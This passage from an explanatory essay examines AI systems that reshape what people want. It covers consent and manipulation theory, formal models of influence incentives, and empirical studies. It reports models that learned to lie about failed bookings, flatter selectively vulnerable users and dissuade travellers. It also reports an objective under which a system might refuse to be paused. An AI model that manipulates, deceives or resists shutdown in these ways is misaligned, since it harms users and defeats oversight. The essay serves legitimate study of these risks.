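| Framings tried | At least one yes, independent tries | At least one yes, if half of people never agree |
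|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

Even in the less favourable case, the system persuades nearly everyone who can be persuaded. Counting only her first answer would help, but the system could test its framings on other people and start with the most persuasive one.

A stronger rule would be to ask her under all ten framings and require at least six yeses. If she had an independent 20% chance of agreeing under each framing, she would pass 0.6% of the time, while someone with a 90% chance would pass 99.8% of the time. This is a good test of whether an answer depends on the wording, provided that somebody other than the system writes the framings. It would not detect an installed want, because someone who really wants the course will say yes however the question is put.

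### When injustice shapes the preference

Enoch offers an explanation of why consent can fail even when it is competent, informed and uncoerced. He thinks consent matters mainly because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two values called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word on a matter, and *nonalienation* is having one's own deep commitments decide it. A friend who hides a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes may bring his life closer to his commitments, but she takes away his last word on whether to smoke.

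Enoch's main example is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully endorses this. Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes, so he rejects theories on which harmony among a person's desires makes them her own. He also rejects conditions on the content of preferences, since unjust means can give a person admirable preferences that are still not fully hers.

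Enoch proposes instead that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The preference is less autonomous when the injustice was more serious or shaped it more. Consent based on such a preference may lack the full force of consent.

Enoch doesn't extend this to every adaptive preference. In one case, a teenager who longs to be a composer learns that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to a successful career in music. Enoch finds this slightly irrational, because she changed her mind to escape the pain of wanting the impossible, and that pain is no evidence of which career is better. But nobody wronged her, so if she gives you her instruments you may keep them. If someone had lied to her about her talent, her gift might not fully authorise you to keep them, whether or not you told the lie. By the same reasoning,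 an AI system could not innocently take advantage of preferences that people formed because others had crushed their ambitions.

Enoch concludes that when injustice has shaped a choice, respect for nonalienation no longer counts against interfering with it. He does not treat this as a reason to interfere, and he holds that the person's sovereignty is still at stake. Without these limits, his test would be dangerous for an AI system to use, because the system could blame a woman's refusals on her unjust upbringing and override them as easily as it discounted her agreement.

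Enoch's claim that consent gets its force mainly from autonomy is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent describes a patient who refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding. His refusal is not autonomous, but current medical practice still forbids the surgeon to operate. If consent also protects people's bodies, or their trust in doctors, a loss of autonomy may weaken a yes without cancelling it. Enoch can accept much of this, since he allows that consent may keep some significance without autonomy.

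Enoch's claim about injustice is harder to defend. He considers a kidnap victim who spends years in a room with a piano and comes to love playing. The unjust kidnapping caused this preference, but few people would say that the victim's love of the piano isn't his own. Enoch replies that the preference must respond to the injustice as such, and admits that he can't say exactly what this means. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, adds a case in which the preference does respond to injustice. A self-sufficient gay man in a homophobic society joins an activist group only because he can't end the persecution alone. Over time he comes to value collective action for its own sake. This preference seems perfectly autonomous, even though oppression directly shaped it.

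In his article for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew suggests that whether consent is effective depends on how the preferences behind it were formed. Holt never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from a partner and from society. By paying attention to the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull, as a shared bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because unjust pressure forced the contact with the first child but left Holt free to judge what it was like. He contrasts this with a patient who accepts risky surgery because everything she has ever read or heard implies that a life without work is worthless. She could think for herself but had no access to other ways of thinking.

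This improves on Enoch's test, but a system can also direct attention. It could send the woman only to the dullest council meetings and let her make up her own mind.

Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. A society might offer women only caring roles and men only self-interested ones, and shape everyone to want the role on offer. Everybody would be satisfied, and nobody's preferences would be extreme. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are defective, but on Enoch's account, whether they are defective depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact about whether it is oppressive.

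A defender of Enoch could point to a right that the society violates regardless of what its members want, such as the right to choose an occupation. This reply works when somebody has closed an option, but the system that talked a woman out of her ambitions left every option open. Enoch allows an earlier violation of autonomy to explain why later preferences are defective, so his test would cover her case if the system wronged her during the conversations, most obviously by manipulating her.

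### Whether the system manipulated her

Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation invalidates consent, but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts, and under several of them the system's conduct would not be manipulation.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. The woman reasoned throughout, so on a strict reading nobody manipulated her. A looser reading would count any non-rational influence, but then someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition covers the system's search through thousands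 of possible conversations, which she never saw. But it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Like Colburn's test, it also leaves out open persuasion.

On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, for instance by making her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account, but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that peer pressure seems manipulative even when it involves no trick. The account also has difficulty with machines, because it depends on what the influencer intends, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes it as influencer-centred. If an optimiser has no view about which feelings suit the woman's situation,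 it cannot be trying to give her unsuitable ones.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It fits a system that waits until a user is lonely one evening because it predicts that loneliness will make her agree, but it fits less clearly if the system has only learned that people say yes more often at nine o'clock.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits optimisers best. He holds that a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. The system chose each sentence because it was likely to weaken her ambition, and would have chosen it whether or not it gave her a good reason to stop wanting the seat. Klenk calls this negligence. Designers can look for it without attributing a state of mind to the system, by checking whether anything in the score it optimises depends on the quality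 of the reasons. A system could pass that check by using only good reasons and picking the ones that favour its plan. That would be less bad than the original conversations, but still one-sided.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, depending on how far someone operates another person like a mechanism. He also thinks it is not typically bad, because much of it eases social life. If he is right, showing that the system manipulated the woman would not be enough to show that it wronged her.

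Having to use some framing doesn't entitle a system to use whichever one gets a yes, though its defenders might argue that it does. The encyclopedia compares this to a man on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival job candidate out of the door.

Generative AI makes hidden influence harder to detect, because a model can write a different framing for every person. Anyone can see and criticise a billboard advertisement, but nobody else may ever see what the system told this woman. Cass Sunstein (2025) has proposed a legal right against manipulation that would apply to AI, and thinks an approximate definition of manipulation is enough for the cases regulators should pursue. That may be enough against human advertisers, but it is riskier against a system that searches for whatever falls just outside the definition.

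### Earlier, later and hypothetical consent

If the woman's present yes is suspect, a designer might instead seek her consent to the whole course before it begins. That consent would at least come from someone the system had not yet altered. Patients do something similar with advance directives, which say how doctors should treat them once they can no longer choose.

An optimiser could meet this requirement by asking for something vague, such as permission to help her be happier, and counting almost anything as help. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket permission and prefer consent to specific procedures. The optimiser could also use any of the six methods to get the earlier yes, if it started early enough. To prevent this, somebody else would have to describe the change to her in detail and ask for her consent before the optimiser raised the subject. Even then she might not understand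 what she was agreeing to, because some experiences change people's values in ways they cannot grasp beforehand.

She could also keep the right to withdraw. The entry on consent suggests that people may be unable to sign away some rights, perhaps including the right to revoke consent to bodily intrusion. But withdrawal would protect her ambition less well than it protects a patient's body, because pain gives a patient good reason to stop a procedure, while each week that the course works leaves her with less reason to stop it. She would be safer if she set a limit on the total change at the start and had someone else check that it was kept.

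A person who endorses a change afterwards has the advantage of knowing what the result is like. Enoch allows that she can make a defective preference her own by endorsing it later. He suggests that she may have to understand what was wrong with how she got it, and that the motives behind her endorsement must not have the same defect. These conditions rule out the simplest trick, in which the system installs approval along with the preference.

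A subtler system could target only people it expects to be glad afterwards that it changed their preferences. Doctors may face this temptation too, since algorithms might one day reliably predict which patients who refuse a treatment would later be glad to have had it. But a patient who refuses has not given permission, however reliable the prediction. Later endorsement may make a preference the person's own, but it doesn't show that the system was entitled to produce it.

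To make her endorsement worth more, the system would have to tell her everything it did and then leave her alone to think. Even that would help only if she could judge the change by values that the system left untouched. If she is still loyal to her town, she may regret losing the wish to serve on its council, but if the system weakened that loyalty too, she may have no reason left to object.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under good conditions, such as being calm and well informed. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious stranger in an emergency. Some bioethicists call this "presumed consent" a fiction because the stranger has agreed to nothing, but doctors can admit that and still claim that he would have agreed if he had been able to decide.

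Philosophers have long doubted that hypothetical consent can make a moral difference. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that the general objections fail once we separate nonalienation (living by one's own commitments) from sovereignty (having the last word). Treating someone who cannot answer as he would have wished respects his commitments, even though he does not get the last word. When someone can answer for herself, hypothetical consent is a poor substitute for asking her, because the AI system would be making a decision that she could have made.

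An optimiser would probably find hypothetical consent the easiest kind to produce, since it need not persuade anyone. It could build a model of the woman, try many versions of "calm and well informed", and report one for which the model predicts a yes. If her real answer depends on the framing, there may be no single fact about what she would have said. Designers could limit the optimiser's choice of conditions by having someone else set them and predict her answer from wishes she recorded before she met the system. They could also allow hypothetical consent only when she cannot answer, so that an actual no always overrides a predicted yes. Even together, these safeguards would not protect her from a system that changed her before anyone recorded her wishes, because her recorded wishes, her actual answer and the prediction would then all support its plan.

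## Formal models of systems that can change what people want

Whether a system would change what a person wants before anyone records their wishes depends on what the system is maximising and how far ahead it plans. A mathematical model of the system has to specify both. Researchers can then work out when changing the person is the system's best available policy, and which objectives remove the incentive to do so.

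### When the scores change with the person

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the *horizon*, which is the number of steps counted.

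A standard Markov decision process (MDP) has one fixed reward function. If that function represents what a woman wants, the model assumes that she will want the same things whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its *dynamic-reward* MDP, the woman has a cognitive state, θ, that includes everything affecting how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so an action can change the world, the standard by which she judges it, or both.

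The model does not distinguish good reasons for a change from bad ones. She moves from one value of θ to another whether she gives up the coast after a wet winter there or after months of evening conversations. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to treat a change of belief as a change in what someone wants. But they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two, because current methods of learning people's preferences also pick up their moods, mistakes and biases.

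### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have.

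One way to settle the matter is to add up Bob's approval at each step. He scores the first conspiracy theory −100 because he is still his natural self, and each later one +100 because he has converted by the second step. Suppose he scores a step 0 if the system does nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step then totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, while leaving him alone always totals 0. Over more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted. This would still be true if natural Bob gave up to 33 points to each step at which the system does nothing, since three such steps total only 99.

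The objective therefore creates an *influence incentive*. Carroll and colleagues define this by comparing the system with one that always does nothing. A policy influences someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would under inaction, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences her. The system need not aim at the change. An objective that rewarded random behaviour would also create an influence incentive if that behaviour happened to alter people's wants.

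A defender of adding up approval might say that Bob is better off converted if the scores are right, or that natural Bob should have scored the first conspiracy theory much lower because of all the ones that would follow. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding their scores also requires 100 points to mean the same to both of them.

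Choosing whatever earns the most total approval can favour influencing a person even when she opposes it both before and after being influenced. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 points to a step at which the system does nothing and 0 to one at which it influences her. Once influenced, she scores everything 20 points higher, so she gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. Her original and influenced selves would both prefer the system to do nothing. But over five steps, doing nothing earns 25 points, while influencing her four times and then stopping earns 85 (0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25). The total is higher only because influence makes her score more generously. A hedonist could reply that the extra points are a benefit if they stand for real happiness. Carroll and colleagues think that when all her selves agree about what the system should do, it should respect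 their judgement.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics cannot show which influence is acceptable. In one example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is on the couch. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired, but once she has more energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired again. They treat her case as having the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would want Bob left alone. An objective that depends only on that structure has to treat the two cases alike. Designers could add detail to the model until the cases differ, but they would have to know which details matter, and philosophers disagree about that.

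### Longer and shorter horizons

The system loses 100 points once by converting Bob and gains 100 at every later step, so converting him benefits it more over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a simple class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible cognitive states, one particular action moves her irreversibly from the first to the second, and nothing happens by chance. If the best average score per step that the system can achieve over an unlimited run is higher after changing her than without ever changing her, then an objective that adds up her momentary approval creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

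The number of points lost in changing her and the size of the later gain affect only how long the horizon must be. If changing her loses 1,000 points in all and then gains a tenth of a point per step, the system recovers the loss after 10,000 steps, which is about 27 years at one step a day or a week at one step a minute. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he goes back to normal when the system stops. It also does not establish whether real people have a more approving state that a system could find.

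A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence, since a system that plans three steps ahead cannot carry out a plan that takes months. But it can encourage others, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people distrust recommendations later. A system that looks only one step ahead ignores that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to make people addicted. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence increases the system's total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

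It can also be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. Suppose engineers train a recommender to pick the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keep retraining it on the results. The recommender chooses only the next video each time, but if its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up behaving like one that plans the whole session.

### Eight ways to choose whose wants count

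Since no choice of horizon removes every influence incentive, designers have to decide which of a person's cognitive states should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides Bob, the table mentions Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. (They adapted him from Parfit's example of the man who wanted to be a poet when he was young.)

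In the formulas, r(θ, t) is the score the person would give step t if she were in cognitive state θ. Her actual state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₑ at the end, and Σ means a sum over all the steps. The system maximises the expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it looks right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through each moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
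| Final reward | Σ r(θₑ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even over a single step, since only the convert's view counts |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | If later changes of mind don't count, there seems to be no reason to cause them | Can lock in the first wants, and can still change them, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the states θ she would probably be in at step t under inaction | Judges her life by the wants she would have had anyway | Gives up on helping her improve on those wants, and still changes Derek |
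| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which her states develop as they would under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out helpful influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | A system cannot exploit a future that it ignores | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ′, t) for one chosen state θ′ | Works well if θ′ is the right judge | Somebody has to choose θ′, and pursuing its wants can still change her |
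| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible θ scores at least as high as inaction, with no wasted improvements | No version of her would have been better served by inaction | Inaction may be the only such policy |

A system that optimizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. One that optimizes initial reward, natural shifts reward or myopic reward leaves Bob's natural preferences alone but turns Derek into a poet, and one that optimizes final reward changes both men. Under the constrained objective or ParetoUD, the system protects both men by doing nothing for either. Under privileged reward, it protects both only if the designers choose the right self for each man.

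Some of these objectives resemble current practice under simplifying assumptions. A recommender that maximises total clicks comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward when people judge an answer after reading it, since the answer may already have swayed them. Kanwal and Tran build on this model and likewise conclude that defining what alignment requires means deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count.

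### Why initial wants do not keep people safe

When the system had to score the woman's life by her original ten wants, meeting two more of them scored higher than either trick. The general form of this fix is called initial reward, and it judges outcomes by what people wanted at the start. It can harm people by keeping them as they were.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. Its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, he will object to them, but his objection doesn't count toward the total, so the system converts him back. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because he may ask each time to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie wanted while he endorsed unhealthy thought patterns might keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question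 them.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a milder case in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but in this model people come to enjoy whatever they do. She could easily help the team by putting an onion in a pot as she crosses the kitchen, but she would then care more about onions and might deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximises her initial reward therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions in case she comes to like them. A robot that maximises her real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions, so she would have more to enjoy if she loved onions, and the robot could block the plates until she did.

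Derek's wants change even though the objective gives the system no credit for changing them. He is not pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and it does so because life as a poet scores highest by his initial wants. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and would score each step −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because these later scores, however low, don't count towards the initial-reward total. Paying for the woman's degree might have a similar effect, since people often leave university wanting different things.

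A system can sometimes satisfy a person's original wants by changing what they want. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he feels worse than before because he is worried and still misses his target.

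### Why caution may permit only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow helpful influence without deciding which of a person's possible selves is right. A policy passes its test of "unambiguous desirability" (UD) if it scores at least as high as inaction over the whole period by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach under any policy. The system must choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would score higher by one state's standards without scoring lower by another's.

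ParetoUD works well for someone who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present self that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. ParetoUD also prevents the system from gaining by making people score more generously, because each self compares policies only by her own scores.

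Natural Bob's scores rule out any policy that shows him a conspiracy theory, so only inaction is left. Every possible self can veto a policy in this way, including selves who would exist only if the system created them. A more persuasive system can create more kinds of selves, and any one of them can rule a policy out. If the system could make anyone oppose any given form of help, ParetoUD would leave it nothing useful to do.

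Yet ParetoUD is sometimes too permissive. It lets the system frighten the thirsty man into aiming for three units of water, because every version of him would rather drink two units than one. His anxiety does not count against the plan, because each version compares the options with his own level of worry held fixed. In the model, people can score what the system does but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such scores might better capture personal autonomy.

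ParetoUD and the constrained objective also need a clear definition of inaction. A video service has to show something, and the choice of default is somewhat arbitrary. If designers took last year's recommendations as the default, any influence those had would be counted as natural.

### Rigging the lesson

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how people would score things in each cognitive state. A real system has to learn this, and if it acts while it is learning, it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) classifies learning processes by how much of this influence they allow.

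Suppose there is a 50% chance that a woman wants to stand for the council, and the system has to find out and then help her. If it can word its question so that she will probably say no, the process is *riggable*, because the system can push the expected result in the direction it prefers.

A process can be *unriggable* and still leave room for manipulation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a woman will want to stand for a seat, and a 50% chance that a rival will stand. The system then persuades her to stand only if nobody else does. The chance that she will want the seat is still 50%, so the system has not shifted the expected result, but she will now want the seat only when it is easy to win.

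An *uninfluenceable* process removes this possibility too. What the system learns then depends only on facts outside its control, as when a scientist updates on evidence she cannot tamper with. Armstrong and colleagues describe a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. It scores the system by what the system would have learned under some fixed policy instead of its own. In experiments, they compare this method with riggable and influenceable learning.

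This has the same difficulty as hypothetical consent, since nobody observes the answer that the woman would have given. It also protects only what the system learns about her, and not her mind. A system could learn Derek's ambition without influencing it at all and still make him miserable by fulfilling it. (Path-specific objectives, which try to remove any reward for results that a system gets by changing people, belong with the question of whether a rule against reshaping minds can be written.)

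### Measuring options instead of satisfaction

All these objectives score events by what somebody wants or would want. A designer could leave wants out and protect people's power to bring about different outcomes. One measure of that power is *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world. In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the later state is what arrives at the other end:

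empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), over all ways of choosing A

A is the person's action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is how many bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the state.

When nothing happens by chance, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach, a result that *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) extends to several kinds of future variable. If she can reach any of four outcomes at will, the capacity is 2 bits. If every action leads to the same next state, the capacity is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains. Unreliable options add less capacity. If she chooses between two doors but goes through the wrong one one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if she always went through the door she chose.

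Making her content cannot raise this figure, because her feelings and wants do not appear in the formula. A slave who can do only one thing has zero bits however happy he is. But for the same reason, the figure does not fall when a system narrows her wants. If it persuades her to want only one of four outcomes, she still has 2 bits, because she could bring about the other three. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states explicitly that the maximisation scores her situation, contains no goal, and does not predict what she will do.

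*Goal Revelation* measures empowerment in bits so that it can be compared with the uncertainty about a person's goal, which is log₂ N bits if she has N equally likely goals. Requiring only that people have enough control for the goals they have would bring adaptive preferences back into a measure that had excluded them. Someone with eight possible goals would need 3 bits. If she had only 2, a system could meet the requirement by reducing her to a single goal, which needs none.

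Berlin's problem of deciding how much each option matters also remains. Someone who can choose among eight breakfast cereals and vote for either of two candidates can bring about 16 combinations, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment. If a ruler takes away her vote and offers her 16 cereals, she still has 4 bits. An assistant that maximised only a person's empowerment could also stop her from using her options. For example, it might keep a pilot in the air because she would have fewer options after landing.

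*AvE* (Du et al., 2020) treats assistance as the task of raising a person's empowerment, measured as the capacity of the channel from her actions to the final states of the environment. This capacity takes a lot of computation to calculate when positions and movements vary continuously, so Du and colleagues devised a substitute that takes less and tested it with people doing a simulated remote-control task. Their method does not model changes in what the person wants or believes. That omission is reasonable when she is steering a machine, but not when an assistant talks to her every evening.

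Empowerment can also depend on what people believe, if the designer calculates it from a person's beliefs about what their actions would do. Telling a prisoner that his cell is unlocked would then raise his score even if the door was locked. An observer who knows the facts can avoid this mistake, but will give full credit for options the prisoner has never heard of.

### Power over many goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The proposed system adds up this power across people and over time, then "softly" maximises the total, favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. Heitzig and Potham studied its likely behaviour in some simple situations and in a small simulated world.

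The measure covers many goals whether or not a person has them, so the system gains nothing directly by persuading her to want less. But it does not seem to lose anything either. How much she can achieve, however, depends partly on what she thinks is possible, so a false belief could increase her power. For example, a student who overrates her chances may study harder and pass an exam that she would otherwise have skipped. Heitzig and Potham list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible side effects of their objective.

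They also expect that the system might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and that its own power might grow faster than theirs. If people can reach many goals only with the system's help, switching it off makes them less powerful by this measure. Their position resembles that of Pettit's prisoner with an obliging warden, whose options depend on the warden's goodwill.

Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are bad, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. This offers little reassurance about manipulation, because the total may leave out what people lose when a system deceives them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the same warning about beliefs. Its analysis also leaves out people's capability to influence one another's power, which would matter if the system helped some people dominate others.

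Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, do model changed values. They argue that a system built to fulfil people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because reducing people's control over their own goals eventually becomes the simplest way to fulfil what they intend. They propose making the preservation of agency a separate objective and penalising its loss directly. Their argument is broader than Theorem 1 but less secure, because they are less exact about when a system would benefit from changing people.

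In one set of simulations, AI systems recommend actions to people and learn from the results. The systems tell the truth and do not coerce anyone, but small random biases can still grow. A system that can affect people's values can change their goals drastically, even though its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

A small but constant influence can move someone's views further than larger random ones. Suppose that other influences push a woman's view up or down by 10 points a day at random, while the system always pushes it down by 1. After 400 days, the random pushes have mostly cancelled out and typically account for a shift of about 200 points in either direction, while the system has moved her view down by 400. This result depends on the other influences staying random, and would not hold if people noticed the drift and pushed back.

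Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems, rather than people, to judge whether people are losing agency, because our feeling of being in control is unreliable and a system could learn to manipulate it. The worry is fair, but a system with this authority could overrule people who insisted that they were free, much as Berlin feared a ruler would. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. To enforce such a limit, someone would have to separate the system's small, steady influence from everything else that changed a person's values.

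## What has been measured: AI systems changing beliefs and choices

Randomised experiments can isolate an AI system's influence on people, because chance decides who talks to the system. They have shown that conversations with AI change what people believe and, less reliably, what they choose. There is much less evidence that AI changes what people want, or that any change lasts.

Changes in belief, choice and desire are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI model tells a woman who wants a council seat that meetings run past midnight. If she accepts this, she has a new belief. If she then decides not to stand, she has made a different choice, though she may still want the seat. The model has removed her ambition only if she stops wanting the seat and doesn't want it again after the conversations end.

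### Training for approval

Formal models predict that a system rewarded for people's approval will influence them if that raises its score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simple training method would teach a language model to do this. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to give more answers like those that had earned a thumbs up and fewer like those that had earned a thumbs down.

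The model learned to manipulate and deceive within a few rounds. In one task a user asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Reporting the error tended to bring bad ratings, so the model learned to claim to have made the booking. In another task users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often.

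Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn flattery even when few users reward it. They trained it on therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to do things like take drugs or steal. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with the others. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

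Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Harmful behaviour fell only a little even when three-quarters of the training data came from safety datasets. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model mostly switched to a different trick. It stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, with questions like whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a small version of the feared case, because the model couldn't give users what they wanted and learned to try to change what they wanted.

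All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers, and they concede that the smoking set-up was unrealistic. They got similar results with other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Theory suggests that systems that plan further ahead have more to gain from influence. The researchers tried to test this by training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable for a proper test.

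Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year that did involve real people. In it, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people came to hold false beliefs about whether an answer was correct, which is very different from a change in what they wanted.

### A week of real conversations

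In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI assistant, in ordinary use, was undermining people's control of their lives. They call this *situational disempowerment* and define it by its effects on beliefs, value judgements and actions. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- **Distorted belief**: the assistant leads her to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
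- **Inauthentic value judgement**: she knows what the forest is like and cares about it, but the assistant pressures her, without her noticing, into putting the economy first.
- **Misaligned action**: she asks the assistant to write her public comment, and the comment does not express her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones such as coding help. They also looked for signs that the effects had occurred, such as a user regretting a message she had sent.

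The table shows rates of severe potential given by Anthropic, which makes Claude and where two of the four authors worked. The last column converts percentages from Sharma and colleagues.

| Effect | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Inauthentic value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Misaligned action | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

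Mild potential for each effect was much more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of them. In some severe cases, the assistant confirmed users' theories that intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

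The users had generally asked for these answers, and Anthropic stresses that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude obliged. This differs from a system optimised to change someone, though one optimised to please people could easily learn to oblige them in this way.

The rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "mild" counted as close to "moderate". The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and had no comparison group, so they often couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed a belief or endorsed one the user already held.

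Their method is also badly suited to detecting changed wants, because it compares a person's judgements with her own values and relies heavily on regret. If a system had changed those values, her judgements would agree with them and she would have nothing to regret. The woman who was talked out of four ambitions and was glad afterwards would probably not appear in these figures. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating a failure to detect value distortion as evidence that none occurred.

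### What users' ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a thumbs up more often than average.

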